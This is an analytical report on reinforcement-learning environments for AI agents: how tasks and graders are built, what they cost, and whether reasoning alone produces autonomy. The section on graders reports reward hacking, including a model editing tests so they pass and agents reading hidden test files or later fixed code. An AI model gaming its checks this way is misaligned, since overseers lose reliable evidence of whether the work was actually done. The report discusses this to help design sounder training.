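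One example is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings. The agent is prompted to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for a given city and dates. It clicks and types to use the site, and the grader checks its final answer. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* gives an example that is harder to grade, in which a simulated customer wants to return an item. The agent has to talk to the customer, follow the shop's written policy, look up the order and issue the refund. The grader checks the final state of the shop's database and whether the agent followed the policy.

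A single copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one task, because a snapshot of a repository is cheap to set up.

Software can even find the programming tasks. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how a project called SWE-rebench does this. It starts with 450,000 changes that programmers proposed to public repositories, and keeps those that solved a well-described problem and came with new or altered tests. A language model works out how to install each program. The software then runs the tests, and keeps a task only if at least one test fails without the programmer's fix and all pass with it. That leaves 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty of the original changes.

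The discount-code bug would make a good task of this kind. The environment would be the shop's repository just before the fix, the prompt would be a complaint that SAVE10 doesn't work, and the grader would be the full test suite.

### Why some tasks teach nothing

Group relative policy optimization scores each attempt at a task against the other attempts in its group. If all of them fail or all of them succeed, they all get the same relative score, so the model learns nothing and the computing power is wasted.

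A group of attempts is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. For an agent that succeeds with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G attempts is:

P(useful) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the agent succeeds 2% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of being useful, compared with 73% for 64 attempts and 92% for 128. This fits what Barber and Denain's interviewees said they wanted, which was tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Training on hard tasks is therefore expensive, because the model needs more attempts at each task and each attempt takes longer.

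A lab that wants its agents to keep improving also has to keep finding harder tasks, because a task becomes less useful for training once the model usually passes it. One interviewee suggested dropping a task when the model passes it about 70% of the time, and including some tasks that the model always fails, since it may be able to pass them later.

### How a grader can go wrong

Under group relative policy optimization, a single success among 64 attempts gets a score of about +7.9, and each failure gets about −0.13. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards whatever the successful attempt did, even if the agent cheated.

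Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score without doing the task. A programming agent might look up a solution online, or open a later version of the repository where the bug is already fixed. Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests to make them pass instead of fixing its code. If a trick like this earns full marks, training makes the agent more likely to use it in other repositories.

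Prime Intellect, a company that provides open software and computing power for training, has seen such cheating in its own training runs. Its *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) explains that the agent works on the same simulated computer as the grader, so it can find test files or expected answers there. The company now hides this material until the agent has finished, but calls this "mitigation, not a guarantee" and plans to move grading to a separate machine.

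Graders also reject correct work. Tests that came with a programmer's original fix may require the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function. An agent that fixes the bug equally well in another way then fails, and training discourages it from using that solution again. Checking that the original fix passes can't reveal this fault, because the tests were written to match that fix.

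Simpler faults are common too. Prime Intellect checked whether each task's tests in several public collections fail before any change to the code and pass after the known fix. Only 2,232 of the 4,703 tasks in one collection, Multi-SWE, passed this check. In SWE-rebench-V2, a later version of the project above, 6,275 of 32,079 tasks remained after checking and filtering. A third collection, R2E-Gym, kept 4,522 of its 4,578 tasks. Well-known benchmarks have faults too. According to 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined.

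### What tasks and environments cost

Most of these prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The price of a copied website comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes Kourabi and Patel's reports. The estimate for computing power comes from Mechanize, a company that sells programming environments.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
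| Copy of a complex application such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| Computing power to train on one task | about $2,400 |

At these prices, 10,000 tasks cost $2 million to $20 million to write and $24 million to run. If each copied application supports 200 tasks, the lab also needs 50 applications, which would cost $1 million at the price of a simple website or $15 million at the price of a Slack copy. The total for tasks and applications would be $27 million to $59 million.

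Because computing costs so much, buying cheaper tasks can raise the cost of each usable one. Suppose a lab buys 1,000 tasks at $200 each, spends $2.4 million on computing to train on them, and only then discovers that half were broken. It has spent $2.6 million on 500 sound tasks, or $5,200 for each. If it had bought 1,000 sound tasks at $2,000 each and spent the same amount on computing, the total would have been $4.4 million, or $4,400 for each.

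Mechanize benefits if customers think this way, and its estimate can't apply to every model. Prime Intellect reports training GLM-4.5-Air, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on programming tasks in two days with six machines. At eight chips per machine and an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, that run cost about $7,000. Under Mechanize's estimate, the computing for three tasks would cost about the same. The estimate probably describes leading labs, which train much larger models and make many attempts at long tasks.

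The price of a task is mostly the price of skilled labour. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the specialists who do the work, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Barber and Denain's interviewees said that supervising experts is harder than finding them, for instance making sure that they don't have a language model write the tasks. A lab pays four to five times as much to be a task's only buyer.

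Training environments stay useful for longer than individual tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe copied websites as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models, so part of what a lab spends on this year's agent also helps train next year's.

In China, developers also pay for recordings of people at work, which a model can imitate. 虎嗅 reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a person using an application, and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a work recording that includes every step.

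### What companies spend in total

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. The environments would cost about a twentieth as much, though the two figures are for different companies. OpenAI's forecasts have since risen. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives $32 billion for training models in 2026 and around $65 billion for 2027.

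Anthropic may have spent much less than $1 billion. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and that this would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Spending of $50 million, for example, would rise to between $150 million and $250 million. The estimate excludes environments that Anthropic's own staff build. For comparison, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October 2026, presumably spread over many years.

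There is no good public figure for spending on environments alone in late 2026. The nearest are for training data of every kind:

- Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. Much of this was for other work, such as experts grading a model's answers. Mercor was also moving further into environments, and in July it bought Deeptune, a startup that builds them, as Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, reports.
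- The six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes estimate that EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays.

Spending on environments also understates the cost of agentic training because it excludes computing. If a lab spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each, it would have 500,000 tasks, and training on all of them would cost another $1.2 billion by Mechanize's estimate. At $200 each, it would have five million tasks, and the computing would cost $12 billion. No lab is likely to use every task this way, but agentic training could still take up a large part of a research budget even when environments are a small part of it.

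### What open-weight developers disclose

Chinese companies that release their models' weights often describe their agentic training but seldom say what it cost. DeepSeek has disclosed the most. The roughly 85,000 agentic tasks used to train V3.2 would have cost $17 million to $170 million at American suppliers' prices, but DeepSeek extracted many of them from GitHub automatically and had an AI agent build others.

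The other companies have revealed less:

- **Moonshot**, which makes the Kimi models, can run more than 10,000 copies of its environments at once, according to Kourabi and Patel.
- **Alibaba** used fewer than 4,000 questions with known answers in the reasoning stage of Qwen3's reinforcement learning. The next stage covered more than 20 kinds of task, but Alibaba didn't publish how many tasks it used. Patel and Kourabi say there were far more than 4,000.
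- **Zhipu**, now also known as Z.ai, worked with Tsinghua University on DeepDive, a public collection for training agents to do research on the web. It has 2,234 questions for reinforcement learning and 1,016 for supervised fine-tuning.

These disclosures probably leave out environments that the companies bought. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that these "played a huge part" in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. According to EconoTimes, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, found that Mercor appears to have sold programming environments to Alibaba. A good agent may therefore have cost more to train than its published recipe suggests.

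### What does the spending prove?

Labs' spending seems to show that reasoning is not enough for autonomy. If better reasoning produced equally good agents, a company could save money by training only on mathematics, where tasks are easy to write and need no simulated workplace. Labs appear to be moving away from mathematics instead. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and the founder of an environment company said that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. The founder has other environments to sell, but Microsoft's experiment with rStar2-Agent points to the same conclusion.

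But companies may also be paying for reliability in profitable kinds of work. Another founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office work for this reason. An accounts department may have no use for an agent that handles 90% of expense claims correctly, but one that handles 99% could be worth a great deal. A lab would pay to raise accuracy from 90% to 99% even if general reasoning alone were enough to reach 90%.

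The amount labs spend on environments is weak evidence of whether autonomy needs more than general reasoning. A lab that spends $19 billion on computing would gain from spending another $1 billion on environments if they made the computing 6% more productive. Some buyers may also be wasting their money. 虎嗅 reports that Chinese developers have begun to calculate the return on their purchases by training models with and without the data, and that they have blacklisted suppliers of messy data. These comparisons would be excellent evidence of how much agentic training adds to reasoning, but companies rarely publish them.

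Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much computing to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pre-train it, and they think Google still used relatively little to post-train Gemini 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned well, but in *GSM-Agent* it usually gave up after about three searches. We would expect this result if acting needs its own training, but the evidence is only suggestive because the estimate covers all post-training, including training in reasoning.

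Patel and Kourabi's reports can support either side. In June 2025 they described tool use as "downstream" of planning and reasoning, and in January 2026 they attributed models' better work in Excel and PowerPoint directly to extra reinforcement learning. Both could be true if a model has to reason fairly well before it can benefit from practice at acting. The safest conclusion from the spending is that companies don't expect reasoning alone to produce reliable agents soon enough to sell. They might pay for a few years of advantage even if they expected better reasoning to make the training unnecessary later.

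### Can anyone withhold agentic training?

A funder can certainly leave training for autonomy out of its own project, as DeepSeek did with V3.2-Speciale. A charity or science ministry could do the same by paying for questions with checkable answers but not for simulated workplaces. In the experiments on small models, training on such questions did little to improve the models' ability to act, so the first condition for a separately fundable capability holds fairly well.

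It is harder for a government to withhold agentic training from others. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the United States could use existing law to stop its companies from selling training data to Chinese labs. If Kourabi and Patel are right about Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, such a ban would have slowed the development of both models. But Chinese suppliers are growing quickly. 虎嗅 reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, sought about $300 million at a $2.5 billion valuation. DeepSeek has also shown that a capable lab can generate many of its own tasks. A ban would therefore raise the cost of agentic training in China, perhaps considerably, but would not prevent it.

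### What does it cost to add autonomy to a released model?

The second condition, that autonomy stays low without the spending, is hard to meet once a model's weights are public, because anyone can train the model further.

The training in Surge AI's experiment with office work would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.6 million. Writing its 363 tasks would cost $73,000 to $726,000 at the prices above, and computing would cost about $871,000. Another company's model supplied the 3,000 example trajectories, so nobody had to record people at work. Most governments and thousands of companies could afford this.

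The trained model would not be a dependable office worker, since Surge AI's model still failed nearly three-quarters of the office tasks kept out of its training. Mercor reported a larger run on a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Training on 1,928 tasks raised its first-attempt pass rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%. At the same prices, that training would cost $5 million to $8.5 million. A few million dollars can evidently buy a substantial improvement, but neither result shows how much more it would cost to match the best agents.

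Alibaba had almost certainly given both Qwen models some agentic training already, so the figures are the cost of improving a mediocre agent. A strong reasoner with no agentic training might cost more or less to train, depending on how much of the needed ability is already latent in it.

Free tasks lower the cost further. In July 2026, Prime Intellect released about 365,000 tasks in a common format. Roughly 198,000 involve software repair and similar programming work, 137,600 involve searching for information, and 28,600 involve using the command line. Writing them all at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost $73 million to $730 million.

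That comparison makes the release look more valuable than it is. Prime Intellect mostly brought together 23 existing collections, many of which other groups had generated automatically, and it has not checked all of them for broken tasks. Some are benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, and a developer who trains on those can no longer use them as a fair test. Still, the company did much of the tedious work by adapting the collections to run with the same software, removing thousands of faulty tasks and storing about 135,000 ready-made environments. Anyone who wants to train a programming or search agent can now start with little more than chips and some expertise.

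The release contains no collection of office tasks, a category for which Barber and Denain found rapidly growing demand. Withholding agentic training from an open model would therefore do little to prevent it from becoming a programming agent, and somewhat more to prevent it from becoming an office agent. Wang and colleagues used a system in which AI models build artificial computers, and a similar system could produce office tasks in large numbers, so even that obstacle may not last.

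If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can write a better scaffold but can't retrain the model without the developer's permission. Some developers allow this. Patel and Kourabi describe an OpenAI service that lets customers train its models with their own graders. A developer who wanted to offer strong reasoning without autonomy would have to keep the weights private and refuse to offer such services for agentic tasks.

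### Do the same environments serve both abilities?

Filing an expense claim on a copy of a web portal trains a model to act, while solving a mathematics problem with one graded answer trains it to reason. A grant could easily fund one and exclude the other. Programming is harder to classify. Short programming puzzles helped produce OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, while labs now train agents on longer tasks in whole repositories, and both kinds of task can use the same sort of grader. A funder who excluded everything longer than a puzzle would exclude the kind of programming task that labs now pay the most for.

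Some tasks can train either general reasoning or autonomous agency. Prime Intellect's search collections mostly contain only questions and a way to score the answers, and the scaffold supplies the search tool. A developer could use the same biomedical question to train one model to answer without searching and another to search for evidence. In that case, a funder who wanted to support only one kind of training would have to restrict the tools, because restricting the questions wouldn't separate the two.

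Large labs also mix the two kinds of training over time. Kourabi and Patel report that labs save trajectories from environments and use them in earlier stages of training for later models. Any reasoning model built on a base model trained this way has already learned from records of agents at work. A funder who wants to advance reasoning alone would therefore have to check the base model's training data, which many developers don't disclose, as well as what the grant pays for.

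## Will better general models make separate agent training unnecessary?

If next year's general models will act well without agentic training, a lab that pays for that training now gains only a head start. Researchers have argued since early 2025 about whether they will, and results from 2026 test some of their predictions. In 2026, models proved famous theorems but still failed at much ordinary office work, so their reasoning seems to be ahead of their autonomy. However, the practice that agents need is getting cheaper to produce, and models may eventually produce some of it themselves. That practice could end up costing almost nothing even if acting remains a separate ability.

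### The case that reasoning is enough

*The Second Half* (Yao, 2025) argues that reasoning lets an agent cope with unfamiliar tasks. Yao divides reinforcement learning into an algorithm, an environment to practise in, and "priors", meaning whatever the system knows before practice starts. OpenAI first concentrated on environments and tried to turn the internet into a game-like one. Its systems learned to play the video game Dota and to control a robotic hand, but skill in one domain did not transfer to another. Pre-training on text later supplied useful priors, but not enough for acting. In 2019, Yao trained a language model to play text adventures. It needed millions of steps to get good at one game, and the skill didn't carry over to the next.

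People do much better at a new game because they can think before they act. A player might reason that the dungeon is dangerous, that a locked chest could contain a weapon, and that it would be best to open the chest first. Yao treats such thoughts as actions that leave the world unchanged. In classical theory, allowing them should make learning hopeless, because they add endless options that earn no reward themselves. If one of two boxes holds $1 million, picking one at random is worth $500,000 on average, but adding infinitely many empty boxes reduces that to nothing. Yao answers that pre-training has made the model familiar with such thoughts, and that some of them help it choose the right action. Once a model can reason as it acts, the same recipe works for software, mathematics and mouse-and-keyboard control. He writes that a method designed for one task might raise the score by 5%,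 while the next general reasoning model raises it by 30% without targeting that task.

Yao admits that he can't fully explain why this works, and his recipe still includes practice in environments. He claims that reasoning helps agents apply what they learn in practice to new tasks, which is weaker than claiming that it makes practice unnecessary. The experiments at Meta on small models fit the weaker claim, since agents that reasoned during training kept more of their skill in other environments.

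Patel and Kourabi of SemiAnalysis propose a simpler mechanism: reasoning training lets a model think coherently for longer, so it can plan, and a model that can plan can use tools well. Their example is OpenAI's o3, which could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in, reasoning about the details and running calculations. OpenAI had not explicitly trained o3 to do this, but it had trained o3 to use tools, so the example may show transfer from other tool use as much as from reasoning. Patel and Kourabi also expect labs to train models in hundreds of specialised domains, which would be odd if tool use simply followed from reasoning.

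In their later report, Kourabi and Patel point out that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. Eighteen months of progress therefore came from post-training alone. This supports Yao's view that pre-training had already supplied much of what an agent needs to know. We can't tell from this which kind of post-training mattered, because OpenAI was expanding both kinds.

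### The case that acting is harder

Ege Erdil, who left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, thinks the abilities that matter most to the economy are agency and adapting plans to changing circumstances. In a March 2025 conversation with Barnett, he said that these had improved far more slowly than mathematics. His example was Claude playing the video game Pokémon Red. Claude had seen so many guides that it could have told a stuck player how to get out of the Mount Moon cave, but it took about 72 hours to get out itself. When Dwarkesh Patel suggested in an interview that the model only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, Erdil agreed but questioned whether that was easy.

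Erdil's explanation is a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Chess programs needed a combined hardware and software improvement of about 100,000-fold to go from club player to world champion level. Human brains differ far less than that, so evolution can't have optimised them much for chess. Almost everyone can carry out a simple errand and adjust when something goes wrong, which suggests that evolution did optimise that ability and that engineers will find it hard to reproduce. Erdil describes the pattern as a tendency with counterexamples.

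In the same interview, his co-founder Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the computing used to train the largest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude over ten years, and that AI had gained a major capability about once every three orders of magnitude: first games, then language, then abstract reasoning and programming. Coherence over very long tasks, agency, and a full understanding of images and sound could each be another. Besiroglu saw room for only three or four more orders of magnitude before the cost became a sizeable share of world output, which is enough for one more capability at the past rate.

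Patel objected that reasoning had seemed just as daunting until developers achieved it with perhaps 1% more computing, so agency might take little extra computing too. Besiroglu answered that reasoning looks easy only because developers had spent years building the base models and methods underneath it. He thought agency might look equally simple in three to five years. Barnett was more hopeful. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he saw agents' failings as bugs that large-scale reinforcement learning, self-play or records of people carrying out plans could fix, but he still expected the fix to come from training aimed at acting.

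Erdil's view of the pace of progress has held up less well than his view of its cause. Agents now complete most short desktop tasks, and METR's software horizons have been doubling every few months, much faster than his view that there was no clear trend in agency would suggest. But labs achieved this with heavy agentic training, which fits his view of the cause. His prediction in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) that agents would be slow and expensive also looks good so far. He wrote that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at agentic tasks. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a skilled person 96 minutes, so it was about 2.4 times as fast, though the two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks.

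Zhu and Cai, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, call reasoning and tool use "necessary but not sufficient" for an agent, though mostly for different reasons than Erdil's. Better reasoning can help an agent choose a subgoal or decide when to stop. But neither better reasoning nor agentic training can determine what a tool has permission to do, whether the agent is seeing the true state of an account, or whether an order went through, because these depend on the scaffold, the environment and the people in charge. The survey is therefore more relevant to deploying a capable agent than to training one.

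### How much practice would be enough?

If agents do need practice, a developer might be able to train them once in a wide enough variety of environments and never have to train them for each new job. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict something like this in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. Before GPT-3, developers usually fine-tuned a language model for each task. GPT-3 had trained on so much text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Barnett et al. think agents are still at the earlier stage, with skills that break down outside the environments they trained in. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce agents that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks.

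They estimate the scale from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years of non-stop work. The reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. To match the computing that leading labs use for pre-training, a developer would need about a thousand times more, and therefore tasks that would take a person about 6,000 years. They round this to an order of magnitude of 10,000 years, similar to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008. The estimate assumes the same number of attempts per task and passes through the data as in R1's training.

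To get that many tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose "replication training". An agent rebuilds an existing program from a detailed specification, and a grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Rebuilding a 10,000-line encryption tool, for example, gives the agent practice in following instructions precisely, recovering from mistakes and maintaining quality over a very long job. Barnett and colleagues doubt that this would be enough to automate all work, since an agent that can build software to a specification may still be bad at management or at planning in other fields.

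Mechanize sells environments to the leading labs, so it would profit if they accepted this argument. Surge AI's experiment is some evidence for the argument, since training on varied office work improved software repair. But a thousandfold increase may be far too small. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing to deliver a gain like the one between GPT generations. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale* also points out that companies often run into problems when they train at a new scale, and are usually moving to a larger one by the time they have fixed them.

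Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, supports training models in environments but doubts the usual method, reinforcement learning. In an August 2025 post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), he writes that pre-training needed internet text, fine-tuning needed written conversations, and the current era needs environments. A model that can act and see the outcome can do much better than one that only imitates experts. He is "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically" because he distrusts reward functions and doesn't think people use this method to learn intellectual tasks. Microsoft's rStar2-Agent had a similar problem with rewards, since rewarding right answers also reinforced the faulty tool requests made along the way. One alternative he mentions is for a model to write down what it has learned, add that to its instructions, and perhaps train on it later.

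Karpathy also thinks models learned to reason by practice. In his review of 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, he describes mathematics and code puzzles as environments in which models "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. On this account, better language models alone didn't produce general reasoning either. Developers had to build environments where models could practise it, and mathematics was a very easy one to build.

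### Patel's dilemma

Patel thinks that paying to train models in particular skills makes little sense if very general AI is near. A supply chain of companies now builds environments that teach models to navigate a web browser or create financial models in Excel. This training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models won't soon learn this way, AI that can do nearly all office work is not imminent. Patel takes labs' spending as a sign that they don't expect models to learn on the job soon.

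He illustrates the problem with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that they could easily train a model to solve. But her lab prepares its slides in its own way, and her job includes many other small tasks like this one. An employer can't build a training pipeline for each of these tasks, and doesn't need to when a human does them.

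One reply is that labs need this training only to build an automated AI researcher, which can then work out how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades, and he notes that an AI researcher wouldn't need to be trained to use PowerPoint. Another reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of most jobs depends on company-specific knowledge.

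A reader commenting on Patel's essay disputes the dilemma, suggesting that practice in enough varied environments might teach a model to adapt to any new situation, taking notes as it goes. The training that Patel calls pointless would then produce learning on the job. Patel comes close to agreeing in his June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he says that reinforcement learning has made agents competent enough to start getting real experience, which they could then learn from. Training beforehand is not pointless if a model has to be a passable worker before anyone will give it work.

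The dilemma also leaves out models that can learn on the job to some degree. Patel himself expects this ability to develop gradually and to take another five to ten years to reach human level. A lab that can sell a trained agent for even two of those years has good reason to pay for the training.

### Mathematics in 2026

The mathematical results of 2026 are the most impressive evidence for the view that autonomy comes with reasoning. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, on the third day of a run. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* describes how OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch reported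 in October that the model had solved or made progress on 372 of them. The most famous result, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, involved more human guidance. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

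A system that works for three days has to keep to its goal, abandon approaches that fail and use what it learned from them. So staying coherent over long periods, one of Besiroglu's possible hurdles, is no longer an obstacle in at least one field. But autonomy is unusually easy in mathematics, because nothing changes while the model works and a failed attempt uses up only computing time. Lean also identifies exactly which step of a proof is wrong, whereas an agent working on an office computer often gets no sign that it has made a mistake.

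A low success rate can also be enough in mathematics. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of its problems, which is a historic achievement because mathematicians can check its answers and ignore the failures. If an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 44 attempts, and a reliable checker can identify the success. The same agent would be useless for filing expense claims, because an employer can't submit 44 versions of a claim to find out which one is right.

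In the same autumn, Hong tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on Wang and colleagues' artificial computers, even with eight attempts at each. Yao had noticed a similar mismatch in 2025, when AI was winning olympiad medals but having little effect on the economy. He blamed the tests, which let an agent work alone on unrelated tasks, while a real job involves other people and builds on earlier work. Erdil would blame the agents instead. Both could be right, since a lab that trains on the wrong kind of task will also produce agents with the wrong skills.

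These results suggest that better reasoning has greatly increased autonomy on tasks where a model can check its own work exactly, but that autonomy lags well behind reasoning on other tasks. None of the results can show the effect of reasoning alone, because the leading developers also train their models to act.

### When AI builds the environments

Agentic training could stop being a significant expense but still be necessary. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* explains that people write benchmark tasks by the dozen or the hundred, which is enough to test an agent but far too few to train one. Researchers have therefore started generating tasks. In 2025, DeepSeek had an agent build artificial environments, and in 2026, Wang and colleagues had agents build whole computer environments containing a user's work.

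Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) write in *Echoverse* that software can now produce synthetic copies of applications in bulk, so the content of these copies matters more than their number. They find that the benefit of training on a copy depends partly on how much of the application's behaviour it reproduces, and on whether it lets the agent practise the particular interaction it fails at. For example, an agent that struggles with refunds would learn little from making purchases in a hundred simulated shops.

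Investors still expect to make money from agent training. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Plato, a San Francisco startup, raised $16 million in October to build simulated jobs for agents. Its backers include Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief. The amount is tiny for the industry, so it is only weak evidence that general models won't soon make such training obsolete.

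Automatic generation of training environments would connect reasoning and acting indirectly. A model that reasons and programs better can build better environments, and those can train a better agent. Acting would remain a distinct ability, because a model would still act poorly without this training, but hardly any developer would skip such a cheap step. Funding only reasoning would therefore also make autonomous agents cheaper for others to build.

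The saving would be uneven, because some work is very hard to simulate. Patel points out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that nobody can rerun an election or the founding of a company a thousand times to see which decision made the difference, and the results may take years. Labs are betting that what agents learn from tasks that can run in a data centre will transfer to work that can't. Patel is doubtful, partly because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remarked that models may do worse with longer records than they trained on. Patel argues that if practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long ones, it is unlikely to prepare one to build a business, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

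### Learning after deployment

For work like this, an agent may have to learn on the job. Yao observes that a Google engineer gets steadily better at fixing a codebase as she learns it, while an agent can fix many problems in the same code without becoming more familiar with it. Similarly, Patel (2025) says in an earlier essay that he spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for producing his podcast and found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of the models.

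An agent can already learn quickly within a single session, but the lessons take up a lot of memory. According to Patel, Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes for each token in the prompt, so a record of a million tokens would fill about 320 gigabytes. Storing lessons in the model's weights takes far less space but requires huge numbers of examples. The programming tool Cursor has a model that learns whether users accept its suggested edits, and it learns this one thing from more than 400 million requests a day, far more data than any single office produces.

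Researchers hope to avoid this problem with on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher has the full record of the session. The student attempts a task, and training moves its prediction of each token towards the teacher's. If the teacher has learned from a week in the shop's repository that the program converts discount codes to lowercase, the student would gradually learn to check for this without having that week's record in its prompt.

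This method needs no automatic grader, and it gives feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives one reward for a whole attempt. But if the teacher drew the wrong lesson from the session, the student learns that too. The feedback also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the rest of the attempt follows from a step the teacher would not have taken. One proposed remedy is to have the teacher rewrite the attempt from the point of the error.

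Patel also describes a more speculative method, which he calls dreaming, in which the model would build a simulation of its user's workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, already did something similar with Atari games. After two hours of real play, it could probably beat a human novice who had played for the same time, but it had also taken dozens of simulated steps for every real one. A workplace is much harder to simulate accurately than an Atari game.

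If either method works, developers could spend less on environments for each new job. The models would still learn to act through practice, but they would get that practice from real work. A government that wanted to slow autonomy could then achieve little by restricting sales of environments. It would have to restrict who may deploy agents, or what developers may learn from their use. Patel expects the first thousand copies of an AI consultant to learn a lot from their work and the next thousand to learn less, so the developer with the most customers might not gain a lasting advantage.

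### What each side should expect next

If Yao and SemiAnalysis are right, each generation of models should need less dedicated training for each new kind of software. For example, a developer could leave tax software out of the training environments, and the agent would still fill in a return almost as well. The gap between a model trained only to reason and a version also trained as an agent should shrink with each generation too.

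Erdil's argument implies that AI progress in mathematics will stay well ahead of progress in ordinary work. In Patel's interview, he and Besiroglu suggested testing whether a model can download a game released after its training ended, so that it can't have seen any guides, and play it to the end. Besiroglu said he would substantially change his mind if models succeeded at this sort of task across many kinds of software, or if OpenAI earned $500 billion in revenue, but not if it earned $100 billion.

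If Mechanize's comparison with GPT-3 is right, agents' gains outside their training environments should catch up with their gains inside them as the training tasks become more varied. In Xi and colleagues' small model, the gains outside were tiny compared with those inside. The comparison is wrong if a lab trains on thousands of years' worth of varied tasks and still sees a similar gap.

Patel gives the most specific timetable. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent could work beside someone for a week, get approval, and pass on what it learned to the underlying model. Labs would then probably buy fewer training environments for common office software and compete harder for the right to learn from customers' work. If they are still paying for environments that teach Excel in 2028, models probably still can't learn such skills on the job.
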